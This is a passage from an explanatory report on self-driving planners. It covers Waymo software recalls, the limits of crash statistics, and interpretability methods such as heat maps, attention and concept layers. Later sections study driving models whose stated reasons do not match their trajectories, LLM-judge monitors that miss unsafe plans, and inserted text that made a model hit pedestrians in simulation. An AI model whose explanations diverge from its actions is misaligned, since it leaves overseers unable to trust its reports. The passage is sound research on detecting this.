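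Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, they updated the whole fleet so that waiting for the bus took priority over clearing its path. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Two reasonable aims conflicted here, as in the example of the van beside the solid line. It is unclear from the notice whether people wrote the priorities or the system learned them. Written priorities might not have prevented the fault, because the old feature hadn't caused this problem until a different component changed.

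The update also didn't end the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint from Austin's school district that five of the 19 violations it recorded came after Waymo's 5 November letter about software updates, though some of those cars may not have received the update yet. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a January 2026 case with a different cause. An empty Waymo stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

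An incident on a flooded road in April 2026 is a clearer example of a bad decision, because the car had detected the danger. An empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's interim remedy, applied the same day, used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood, but did not change how the cars decide whether to enter water.

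Failures to recognise a hazard are often hard to separate from failures to prioritise it. In May 2026, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Waymo suspended freeway driving, then changed the software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. The new software also slows the car when it may be in a construction zone, which helps with either fault.

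### What a software update does to the evidence

The school bus fault appeared overnight in cars that already had an excellent safety record. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine every software release since its driverless service began, so the record is an average across many releases, some no longer in use. The current release may be better or worse than that average.

Waymo defends pooling crash data across software versions. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total because its fleet has grown so fast, and that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, such as automatic braking from several manufacturers. It uses separate tests to approve each release. Pooling is reasonable if updates change the driving only slightly, but a new prediction method in August 2025 changed what a car did at a school bus.

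If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every eight weeks, each release covers 32 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate for that release alone would be 3 / 32 million, or 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles. That is nearly eight times the US average, so no release would be in use long enough for its death record to show that it was safe.

Crash counts can show whether an update has made common crashes more frequent. At their present rate, Waymo's cars would have about 21 injury crashes in 32 million miles. An update that doubled the rate would raise that to about 43, an increase engineers would be very likely to notice. But crash counts would never have revealed the school bus fault, because it caused no collisions. Waymo found it by tracking how its cars behaved.

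### Why the record can't rank planners

Waymo's results are good evidence that a car with a largely learned planner can crash much less often than human drivers do. They can't show that the same car would do worse with written rules, because Waymo and Tesla both rely on learned driving and no fleet with a rule-based planner has published a comparable record.

Waymo's and Tesla's fleets also differ in many other ways that affect crashes. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar, uses detailed maps and checks each trajectory before the car follows it, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo's remote staff advise the car, but Tesla's sometimes drive it. Streets and speeds differ too. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the crashes of human-driven cars. A low rate of intersection crashes might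 come from good decisions about when to enter a gap in traffic, or from sensors that detect a speeding car earlier.

Teoh and colleagues report a 68% reduction, and cite reductions of 64% for Google's early self-driving cars in a 2017 study and 55% for Waymo in a 2024 study. The planner changed greatly over that time, but so did the sensors, the cities and the way researchers counted crashes, so comparing these figures doesn't isolate the planner's effect.

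A fair test of learned and rule-based planners would put them in identical cars, with the same sensors, maps and checks, and assign them at random to the same streets. No company appears to have published such a test. At Waymo's current rate of injury crashes, each planner would have to drive about 70 million miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting that one had half the other's crash rate, and about 530 million miles to have the same chance of detecting a 20% difference.

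## Whether a learned planner can show what its decisions rest on

Crash records can show that a planner has a fault, but seldom what the fault is. To repair a learned planner or know when to distrust it, engineers have to find out which parts of a scene produced a decision. There are several methods for doing this, and most produce results that look convincing, such as a camera image with the pedestrian highlighted in red.

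Such a picture can show the scene accurately but give the wrong reason for the car's decision. In the earlier example, the car waits because of brake lights and not because of the pedestrian, so a display that highlighted the pedestrian would be misleading. Researchers can catch this error by changing one thing at a time. If the car still waits when they remove the pedestrian but goes when they remove only the brake lights, it was responding to the brake lights.

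### Heat maps

A heat map colours the camera image by how much each part seems to affect the network's output. One common kind estimates how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the output. Engineers can make such maps for a trained network without retraining it, which is partly why they are popular.

*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) summarises checks on whether heat maps show what a network's decisions rest on. When researchers replaced a network's learned settings with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned, many heat maps stayed the same. Those maps must have reflected the image itself, perhaps its sharp edges, rather than the network's decision. In driving, a popular method called Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the policy never used.

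Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, made heat maps for individual features inside end-to-end planners and warn that the maps "may be deceptive". A feature might respond to the weather, which has no particular place in the image, or to the car's own speed, which isn't in the image at all. In the GTRS planner, the structure of the network also tended to put strong colour in the centre of the image. The car ahead usually appears there, so a viewer could easily mistake the colour for a response to that car.

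A heat map is more persuasive if an experiment shows that the highlighted regions affect the policy's decisions. *SPHINX* (2026) reports that removing those regions clearly changed a policy's steering, while removing random regions of the same size didn't. The effect disappeared when the car was already committed to a sharp turn. This is evidence that the highlighted regions mattered, although random regions are an easy comparison to beat, since many will contain only sky or empty road. The experiment also shows only where the policy found its information, so if a region contains a pedestrian in front of a parked van, the policy could be using either.

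### Attention weights

Many planners are transformers, networks that combine information through a mechanism called attention. For each output, the network gives every object a weight and mixes their information in those proportions:

mixture = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where a₁ + a₂ + … = 1

Here v is a numerical description of an object and a is its weight, which measures only how much of that description enters the mixture. If the car ahead has a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian 0.1, it doesn't follow that the car matters six times as much. Later layers may discard most of what came from the car, and their output may depend strongly on the little that came from the pedestrian.

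Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested how far attention can be trusted in PlanT 2.0, the imitation planner whose shortcuts Gerstenecker and colleagues exposed. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed the objects one at a time and measured how the plan changed:

relevance = the larger of (change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s) and (average shift in path / 1.5 m)

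An object counted as relevant if its relevance score was above 1. For example, if removing a slow van raises the planned speed from 8 to 12 m/s, the van's score is at least 2. The researchers needed these thresholds because PlanT 2.0's plan depends on the order of the objects in its input. In 1% of cases, reordering the same objects changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s.

They then checked whether attention picked out the same objects. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight sets of attention weights each, and the table shows results for the sum of all 64. The first two columns of figures use a lenient threshold and give the share of relevant objects that attention flagged. The last column uses a strict threshold and gives the share of flagged objects that were relevant, in scenes where attention flagged only one.

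| Road | Found, one relevant object | Found, two relevant objects | Flagged objects that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, one lane | 98.3% | – | 27.9% |
| Straight, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Junction, one lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention did well only at finding the one car that mattered on a simple road, and even there most of the objects it flagged had little effect on the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez think attention tends to favor whatever is directly ahead, possibly because PlanT 2.0 learned from a rule-based driver that uses IDM. In one junction scene, attention flagged a car ahead that was already leaving and missed another that was crossing the self-driving car's path.

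Removing objects one at a time can overlook real causes. If two stopped cars stand close together in the lane, the self-driving car has to stop whichever one the researchers remove, so they may count neither as relevant. Some of attention's false alarms could therefore be real causes. But this can't explain the misses, because in those cases removing the object did change the plan.

### Detected objects and cost maps

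A readable output, such as UniAD's list of detected objects, may or may not explain a decision, depending on where it sits in the network. Often it is a side branch, meaning that the planner uses the same internal numbers as the list but not the list itself. The list can then include a pedestrian who has no effect on the plan, or omit one who does.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* that side outputs in general help people understand what information a network has extracted, but don't identify the internal features that the planner uses to produce or choose a trajectory. In the 31 crashes that Look attributed to UniAD's planner rather than its perception, an engineer who checked only the object list might have found nothing wrong.

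A cost map can be more closely connected to the decision. The network divides the road into small squares and gives each one a penalty, and the planner adds up the penalties along each candidate trajectory. Suppose the penalties total 2 + 2 + 9 = 13 for going through the junction and 5 for waiting. The planner waits because of the 9, since the total for going would otherwise be only 4. If the planner chooses by these totals alone, the explanation is faithful. However, the map doesn't show whether the network gave that square a 9 because of a pedestrian, a shadow or something else.

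### Looking for concepts inside a network

Researchers can also search a finished network for features that have recognisable meanings. This is difficult because a single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained on the first one's internal numbers, tries to separate them by rewriting those numbers with a dictionary:

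x ≈ Dz, where most entries of z are zero

Here x is the planner's internal state, D is the dictionary, and z records which entries are active and how strongly. Researchers look at the scenes that activate an entry most and give that entry a name, such as "car ahead".

An active entry isn't necessarily a reason for the planner's choice. In one of Motzkus and Bernhard's scenes, an entry for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the planner's chosen trajectory, which went straight on. They found that "car ahead" entries influenced GTRS's score for obeying traffic lights, perhaps because stopped cars and red lights often occur together in the training data. A planner that relied heavily on this association could respond correctly to lights in a queue but misjudge them when it was first in line. In another planner, iPad, removing the rear camera changed none of the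 entries, so that camera probably contributed nothing to the driving.

Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off entries associated with mistakes, which improved the planners' scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. This is better evidence that the entries contribute to the mistakes than a plausible name for them would be. But the dictionary only approximates the planner's internal state, and the approximation can affect driving. On a scale from 0 to 1, GTRS scored up to 0.552 with 1,024 entries, compared with 0.418 with 128. The larger dictionaries spread information about the car's own motion over more entries, which made them harder to interpret in that respect. The researchers chose 256 entries.

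Gagvani and colleagues tried the same approach on a small planner with one camera, and tested it with edited images. They turned a green light red in a picture, left the car's recorded motion and route command alone, and ran the planner again. In one example, the planned trajectory changed from driving on to a full stop, and a few dictionary entries changed sharply. This shows that the planner responded to the light, provided the editing software altered nothing else that mattered.

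To test whether those entries caused the braking, the researchers increased them one by one without editing the image. If an entry that rises when a light turns red also causes braking, increasing it should make the planner brake. The direction of the effect matched the entry's response to the edits in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so an entry's response to the edits accounted for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Many of the entries that looked like explanations had little effect on braking.

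The planner also relied less on its camera than one might hope. Gagvani and colleagues varied the image, the route command and the car's recent motion separately, and found that the command and the motion alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the dictionary entries. All of these tests were open-loop.

### The Concept-Wrapper Network

Researchers studying a trained network have to guess which concepts the planner uses and then test those guesses. A concept layer instead forces the decision to pass through concepts that people chose beforehand. The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) is the most thorough attempt to do this in a real car, and researchers from MIT and Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026.

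The planner it modifies is a learned one that considers a set of possible trajectories. A network turns the scene and each trajectory into a long list of numbers, which have no obvious meaning, and a final "reward layer" turns those numbers into a score. The car follows the trajectory with the best score:

original score = reward layer(internal numbers)

CW-Net removes this last layer and puts two parts in its place. A concept classifier estimates how strongly each of a set of named concepts applies, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer then scores the trajectory from those estimates alone:

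concepts = classifier(internal numbers)

new score = new reward layer(concepts)

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the classifier learned from 130 million scenes with labelled concepts. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions so that the car would drive much as before.

Suppose the car stays where it is, and the classifier gives the forward trajectory 0.9 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 0.05 for "close to cyclist". An engineer can set the 0.9 to zero and recalculate the scores. If the forward trajectory now scores highest, that concept was keeping the car in place. The new reward layer receives only the concept values, so anything else in the scene can affect the choice only by changing one of them. The explanation is therefore faithful by construction, whereas a heat map needs a separate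 experiment to show that it is related to the decision.

However, the guarantee applies only to the numbers, not to their labels. The classifier might give 0.9 to "approaching stopped vehicle" because of a stopped vehicle, or because of something that often appeared near stopped vehicles in its training data. Small differences in a score can also carry information that its label doesn't suggest. If the classifier tended to output 0.64 in rain and 0.61 in dry weather, the reward layer could learn to favor different driving in rain, and the display would not show that rain had affected the decision.

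A list of active concepts also doesn't show how the reward layer weighs them. If three concepts have high values, the driver can't tell from the display alone which one determined the decision. If the planner has no concept for a police officer directing traffic, for example, the list can't include the officer as a reason, even if the officer affects the values of other concepts.

The version of CW-Net with the guarantee replaces the part of the original planner that makes the final choice, although MIT News describes CW-Net as explaining the original model without altering it. Its explanations are therefore faithful for the new planner, and for the original only as far as the two decide for the same reasons. A company that wants the guarantee has to use CW-Net to drive the car. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the work, reports that CW-Net's driving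 performance was within 1% of top planning algorithms. That suggests the readable layer reduces performance only slightly, but two planners with similar averages can still differ in a particular scene.

### Three tests on a track

The researchers tested the system on a private track in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver. They used an earlier experimental planner that Tomov says had "notable gaps", which made it a good subject for explanations.

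In one test, nearby vehicles kept the car from moving, and the relevant concept was "close to vehicle". This is the weakest evidence of the three cases. For this test, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, used a variant in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner's scoring. The planner could decide without using the concepts, so "close to vehicle" could have described the scene correctly without being the reason the car stayed put.

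In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers took it away. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" one because of its training data. The message still correctly identified why the planner stopped the car, which is what an engineer needs to know. Someone who believed the cone was responsible might have spent weeks collecting recordings of cones. The display couldn't show why the planner responded to an empty stretch of track as if a stopped vehicle were there.

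In the third and most worrying test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" was low. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception software detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner didn't take cyclists as an input. MIT News's description of the model as not properly configured to detect the cyclist is therefore slightly misleading. The planner's chosen trajectories would have led to a collision, and a back-up braking system overrode them each time.

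Without the display, each of these stops would have increased the safety driver's confidence in a planner that had no information about cyclists. This is a real-world example of the danger Borquez and Fisac showed with simulated racing cars, where a good safety filter hid a bad policy. The driver became more careful after seeing the low value, before anyone had worked out the full cause.

This case also contradicts Motional's broadest claim for the method. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". With the cyclist, no concept triggered the braking, because the back-up system acted after the planner had made its choice. CW-Net can explain only the planner, but a driver needs to know about the whole car. A display that also showed when the back-up brakes had taken over would have revealed the problem without the need to infer it from a low number. It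 would also be much easier to build than a concept layer.

### Whether the explanations help people

One safety driver's reactions on a track are weak evidence about people in general, so the researchers also ran online studies. The Rundown describes two from the *Nature* paper. In one, nine Motional experts and 30 other people tried to predict what the car would do. The other compared the concept display with a display of speed and steering, and had 99 participants after attention checks. The researchers report that showing the concepts improved predictions, including during surprising events in the larger study.

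The comparison with speed and steering is sensible, because any extra information might help people concentrate. But the larger study used recordings of human driving on public roads in Las Vegas, so the concepts on the display hadn't caused the movements that participants saw. A label such as "approaching stopped vehicle" could help just by pointing out something in the scene. The study is therefore better evidence that concepts help people follow traffic than that they help people spot a planner's mistakes, which was the benefit found on the track.

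In their 2024 preprint, which reports an online study of 120 participants, Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth driving case because the concept on the display had not caused the braking. The participants who saw that explanation had still changed their views of the car. People evidently can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, so they depend on the designers to have checked.

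The concept labels are another weak point. The preprint reports an F1 score of 0.31 for the concepts. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that found half of all nearby cyclists, and was right in 22% of its alarms, would have an F1 score of about 0.31. For a rare concept, this isn't quite as bad as it sounds, because the classifier can still be right in most scenes. If 100 of 10,000 scenes contain a nearby cyclist, and the classifier finds 50 of them and raises 177 false alarms, it is right in almost 98% of scenes. For a safety driver, though, the missed cyclists and false alarms matter more than overall accuracy. According to The Rundown, the *Nature* paper's supplementary results also show classification errors.

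Better labels would help, but some surprising values would still be hard to interpret. If the value for "close to cyclist" is low when the car is next to a real cyclist, the planner may lack information about the cyclist, as on the track, or it may have the information but the classifier failed to turn it into the right concept. With CW-Net in control, both failures are dangerous, because the new reward layer can't use what the concepts leave out. In the parallel variant, the second failure would affect only the display, and the car might still be responding properly to the cyclist.

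The tests covered few situations and one type of planner, and nobody has shown that the explanations prevent crashes. Drivers also needed time to make sense of the probabilities. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres while its driver spends two seconds reading a screen, and in the cyclist test the driver most needs to watch the road during those two seconds. Engineers who read the same concept values in a log afterwards aren't under this time pressure. Unlike the driver, they can also remove the cone, change one value at a time, and run the scene again.

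## Whether a driving model's stated reasons match what it does

Some newer driving models write a sentence to go with every plan. These vision-language-action models (VLAs) take in camera images and produce both a trajectory and text about the scene, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". A passenger or crash investigator could understand that without training, more easily than a row of concept values. But even when the sentence and the trajectory are both sensible, the sentence may have had no effect on the trajectory.

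### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a trajectory

Much of the research on this problem uses Alpamayo, a family of VLAs from NVIDIA that anyone can download. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design. The network converts images from several cameras and the car's recent motion into tokens, the small units that language models work with. A model trained on images and text then writes the reason one token at a time. Finally, a separate decoder sets the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds by producing 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. In NVIDIA's road tests, the whole process took 99 milliseconds.

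Alpamayo's decoder draws on both the written reason and the image features, as Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLADriveBench*. Information from the images can therefore reach the trajectory without passing through the text, whereas a concept layer forces the decision to pass through the concepts.

NVIDIA found that earlier datasets of driving explanations contained vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant remarks about sunny weather, and causes that appeared only later in the video. For its own training dataset, people and automatic labelling software identify the moment of a driving decision and list only causes visible before it. They choose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list that includes yielding and changing lanes, then write a sentence connecting the causes to the decision.

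The network first learns to reproduce these examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards reasons that another AI model rates highly and trajectories that match the stated manoeuvre. NVIDIA reports that this second stage improved the ratings by 45% and the match by 37%. These gains are less impressive because training rewarded closely related measures. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the downloadable version of Alpamayo-R1 went through only the first stage. Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, went through both.

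### Three ways a reason can fail

Suppose the car is waiting at the junction and the model outputs "wait for the pedestrian at the crossing". That sentence might not match the scene, because there may be no pedestrian, or it might not match the model's trajectory, which may have the car drive on. It could also match both but give the wrong cause, for example if the car is waiting because of brake lights.

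Anyone with the video and the planned trajectory can check whether a driving model's explanation mentions a pedestrian who isn't there or describes a stop when the car drives on, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the stated reason caused the decision.

### 150 reasons checked by hand

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the model in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. They counted a reason as reliable if the images supported its facts, the manoeuvre was safe, and the facts justified the manoeuvre.

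Fifty of the reasons, a third of the total, failed. Of these, 43 relied on something the images didn't support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. The other seven involved an unsafe manoeuvre, in one case moving left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane.

| Stated decision | Reliable reasons |
|---|---|
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
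| Change lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yield | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 |

The stated reasons were most reliable for routine driving, where explanations are least needed. They were often wrong for lane changes and yielding, which require judging gaps and other drivers. Supporters of learned driving expect it to do better than written rules in these same situations.

For the 100 reliable reasons, annotators then judged whether the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre and, separately, whether it was safe.

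| Trajectory | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reason | 72 | 2 |
| Doesn't match | 19 | 7 |

The trajectory didn't match the model's stated reasons in 26% of cases. Of the mismatched trajectories, 27% (7 of 26) were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matched ones. If matching were unrelated to safety, a gap this large would appear in only about 1 in 1,000 such samples. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the true unsafe rate among mismatched trajectories could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 48%.

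Yu and colleagues chose scenes to cover as many road types and decisions as possible, so rare manoeuvres are probably overrepresented and these percentages don't describe ordinary driving. One annotator labelled most of the pairs. A second independently labelled ten and disagreed on only one label. On a separate set of hazardous scenes, the two annotators agreed about reliability in only 13 of 19 cases.

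*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) reports more alarming figures for Alpamayo-R1. The study used an automated keyword search to compare the model's stated reasons with labelled objects. In a third of 282 outputs, the reason left out a nearby pedestrian, and 37.9% of announced stops didn't appear in the trajectory. Both figures probably overstate the problem. The method counts pedestrians up to 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side, including people on the pavement who don't affect the decision, whereas Alpamayo learned to mention only what does. It also counts a stop as missing if the car is still moving faster than 0.5 m/s at the end of the plan, even if it is braking for a light further away.

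### A monitor that compares the plan with the reason

If mismatched trajectories are more often unsafe, a runtime check could look for mismatches. Yu and colleagues first tried translating the sentence and the trajectory into actions from a fixed list and comparing the two. This worked badly, with an F1 score of 0.38, because people and models can describe the same manoeuvre in many ways.

They then gave the sentence and the car's planned positions and speeds to an AI model acting as a judge. The judge scored how well they matched from 1 to 5, and the monitor raised an alarm at 1 or 2. Bends in the road often misled this version. In one scene, Alpamayo's stated reason was to nudge left around a bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The judge flagged a mismatch, although the road curved right and the car had moved left within its lane.

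The lane-aware monitor corrects for this with a map. It finds the route that best fits the trajectory by minimising

Σ e_k², summed over the planned positions

where e_k is the sideways distance from the centre of the lane at position k. The judge then receives these distances too. In the scene with the bin, they showed the car moving from 0.96 metres right of the lane centre to 0.54 metres left of it, and the judge accepted the plan.

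Lane information improved the results with all four judges:

| Judge | F1 without lanes | F1 with lanes | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

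The last three columns are for the lane-aware version. Only Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, comes close to keeping up with ten new plans a second, and it raised the most false alarms.

Even with a better judge, most of the false alarms on safe plans would remain, because 19 of the 91 safe plans really didn't match their stated reasons. A perfect consistency monitor would therefore still flag about a fifth of the safe plans. That might be acceptable for choosing which plans engineers review later, but a car that braked at every alarm would be undriveable. With Qwen as the judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were real mismatches from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

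The monitor also can't catch an unsafe plan that matches its stated reason. This accounts for the two unsafe plans that every judge missed, and for five of the 15 in the set of hazardous scenes. A physical safety check could catch some of these because it tests the trajectory, regardless of the stated reason.

The scores also exclude cases with unreliable reasons, which people had removed by hand. Eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full set of 150 had unreliable reasons, so the monitor's seven detections account for less than half of the unsafe trajectories. A car would have to identify unreliable reasons by itself, and nobody has shown that it can.

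### Changing the reason while keeping the images

Researchers can test whether a reason affects the trajectory by replacing the text, leaving the images alone, and seeing whether the plan changes. Nguyen and colleagues did this in the CARLA simulator. As a control, they took out each model's own text and put it back, which changed nothing.

On an empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 was given a reason to brake for a car that wasn't there. The distance it planned to cover in two seconds fell by 0.39 metres on average, while a reason to accelerate increased it by 0.08 metres. The effect built up when the false reason to brake was repeated throughout a drive, and after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20 metres less than normal.

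ORION, another VLA, responded very differently. The text affected its trajectory, but the meaning of the text had no effect. One of its own braking reasons shortened the plan by 0.44 metres, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

Comparing only the models' stated reasons with their actions would have reversed the ranking, putting ORION above Alpamayo 1.5. ORION's stated intention agreed with its action in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance, while Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% in one situation. ORION's text and trajectory evidently agreed because both responded to the same images. Alpamayo scored badly partly because its text still gave slowing down as the intention after the car had slowed until it was barely moving.

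If a model's stated reasons affect its driving, a wrong reason can cause a crash. Alpamayo 1.5 normally stopped every time for a pedestrian near the kerb, but when Nguyen and colleagues inserted text calling the road clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four runs. With the inserted text, it also hit a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four runs, but it always stopped for a car blocking the lane. A strong link between reason and action is therefore a risk as well as a benefit if a third of the reasons are unreliable, as in the sample from Yu and colleagues.

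CARLA's images differ from the real recordings that Alpamayo learned from, which probably made it rely more on the text. Manalu and colleagues therefore tested it on real driving recordings. They changed the decision in the text, for example from nudging left to nudging right, and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The trajectory moved by 0.48 to 0.64 metres on average, which is 14 to 19% of the shift from blanking out the cameras. For ORION and a third model, AutoVLA, changing the text's meaning had only about a fifth of the effect of deleting the text or replacing it with filler.

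Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are weakly linked. Their conclusion is convincing for ORION and AutoVLA but less so for Alpamayo 1.5, because blanking the cameras removes the entire scene, whereas swapping a left nudge for a right one should move the car only a metre or two. The measure also records how far the plan moved, not whether it carried out the new manoeuvre.

Their most striking result also needs careful interpretation. When Alpamayo 1.5's reason mentioned going left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. But they judged the side by the trajectory's sideways endpoint, and on a bend a nudge to the left can end on the right, as in the scene with the bin. AutoVLA did much better, with 187 of 202, but its left and right trajectories typically ended seven metres apart. Many were probably full turns,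 and a bend is unlikely to change the side on which those end.

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object named in the model's stated reason. The model's new text never mentioned the missing object, so the reasons depended on what the cameras showed. But the trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, the stated manoeuvre changed from nudging right to nudging left, while the planned path stayed almost the same. They don't report how often the text and trajectory disagreed.

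### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

A model can drive better when it writes a reason, even if the reason is not a faithful explanation of its decision. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the result.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) provide evidence that written reasons are useful. Alpamayo-R1's average distance from the human driver's path was 2.06 metres when it wrote reasons and 2.33 metres when they stopped it from doing so. The extra computation involved in writing could explain some of this improvement, regardless of what the words mean. The model had also learned to write a reason before each plan, so skipping that step put it in an unfamiliar situation. Ghosh and colleagues designed their language-based planner to work with or without written text. It produces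 about 20 plans a second without text and about ten with it, so writing an explanation that the plan doesn't require roughly halves its speed.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj mainly studied the effect of degraded camera images, adding noise, fog or changes in brightness to 1,996 recorded scenes. When the disturbance changed Alpamayo-R1's stated reason, the trajectory moved 5.3 times as much as when the reason stayed the same. They don't treat this as proof of causation, because a degraded image could change both outputs separately. They propose using a changed reason as a warning sign, but their test compares each disturbed image with a clean copy, which a car in real fog doesn't have. The text alone gave no warning either, because the model described the lane ahead as clear just as confidently when the images were degraded.

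A monitor that checked only the stated reasons would also miss some changes in trajectory. When Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered the front camera, Alpamayo-R1 produced a different trajectory with an identical reason in 14% of cases.

Training for better trajectories doesn't reliably produce better reasons. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning, and the trajectories often improved even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse. They therefore built a critic called Pinocchio, which checks the chain from images to trajectory:

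consistency = R(images, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, manoeuvre) × R(manoeuvre, trajectory) × R(justification, trajectory)

Each R is 1 if the two parts fit together and 0 if they don't, so a single 0 makes the whole answer inconsistent. The researchers trained a driving model with the critic's estimates as part of the reward. On about 20,000 German scenes, 61.4% of this model's answers passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded mainly for accurate trajectories. The critic-trained model's average trajectory error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17.

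Google's Gemini model both labelled the critic's training data and judged these results, so some of the improvement may come from learning Gemini's preferences. In a check of 100 answers, Gemini's labels matched the human majority's 87 to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues also edited 66 scenes to add hazards such as a falling cyclist. Their model's stated reason and trajectory were both appropriate to the hazard in 7.6% of these scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

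Foutter and colleagues prove that a fully faithful model would pass all five checks, assuming the checks are perfect. They point out that passing all five doesn't prove a model is fully faithful. A model that wrote about the pedestrian but waited because of the brake lights would also pass.

### Learning reasons from a rule-based planner

People who label driving recordings have to guess why the driver acted, but a rule-based planner's log records why it chose a trajectory. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* therefore uses these logs as training data. It ran three rule-based planners in simulation: the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a version of IDM that can change lanes, and PDM-Closed. It converted each log into four-part text covering the scene, the active constraint, the options considered and the decision. It then trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to write this text followed by the planner's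 trajectory.

With three cameras, the model's average error over three seconds was 0.47 metres when it learned only the trajectories, 0.28 metres when it also learned a shorter version of the reasons, and 0.26 metres when it learned the detailed reasons. With detailed reasons, the share of plans that strayed too far from the target trajectory fell from 8.3% to 6.4%. The target was always the rule-based planner's trajectory, so these figures measure how closely the model copies the planner and don't establish whether it drives more safely.

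The researchers argue that the reasons are tied to the trajectory by construction. That is true of the rule-based planner, but the VLA is a different system that learns to imitate both the log and the trajectory, and it could learn to produce each separately from the images. PlanT 2.0 imitated a rule-based driver but responded to the car's angle instead of the oncoming traffic. If it had also learned to copy that driver's log, it might have written "the road is clear" while pulling out into traffic.

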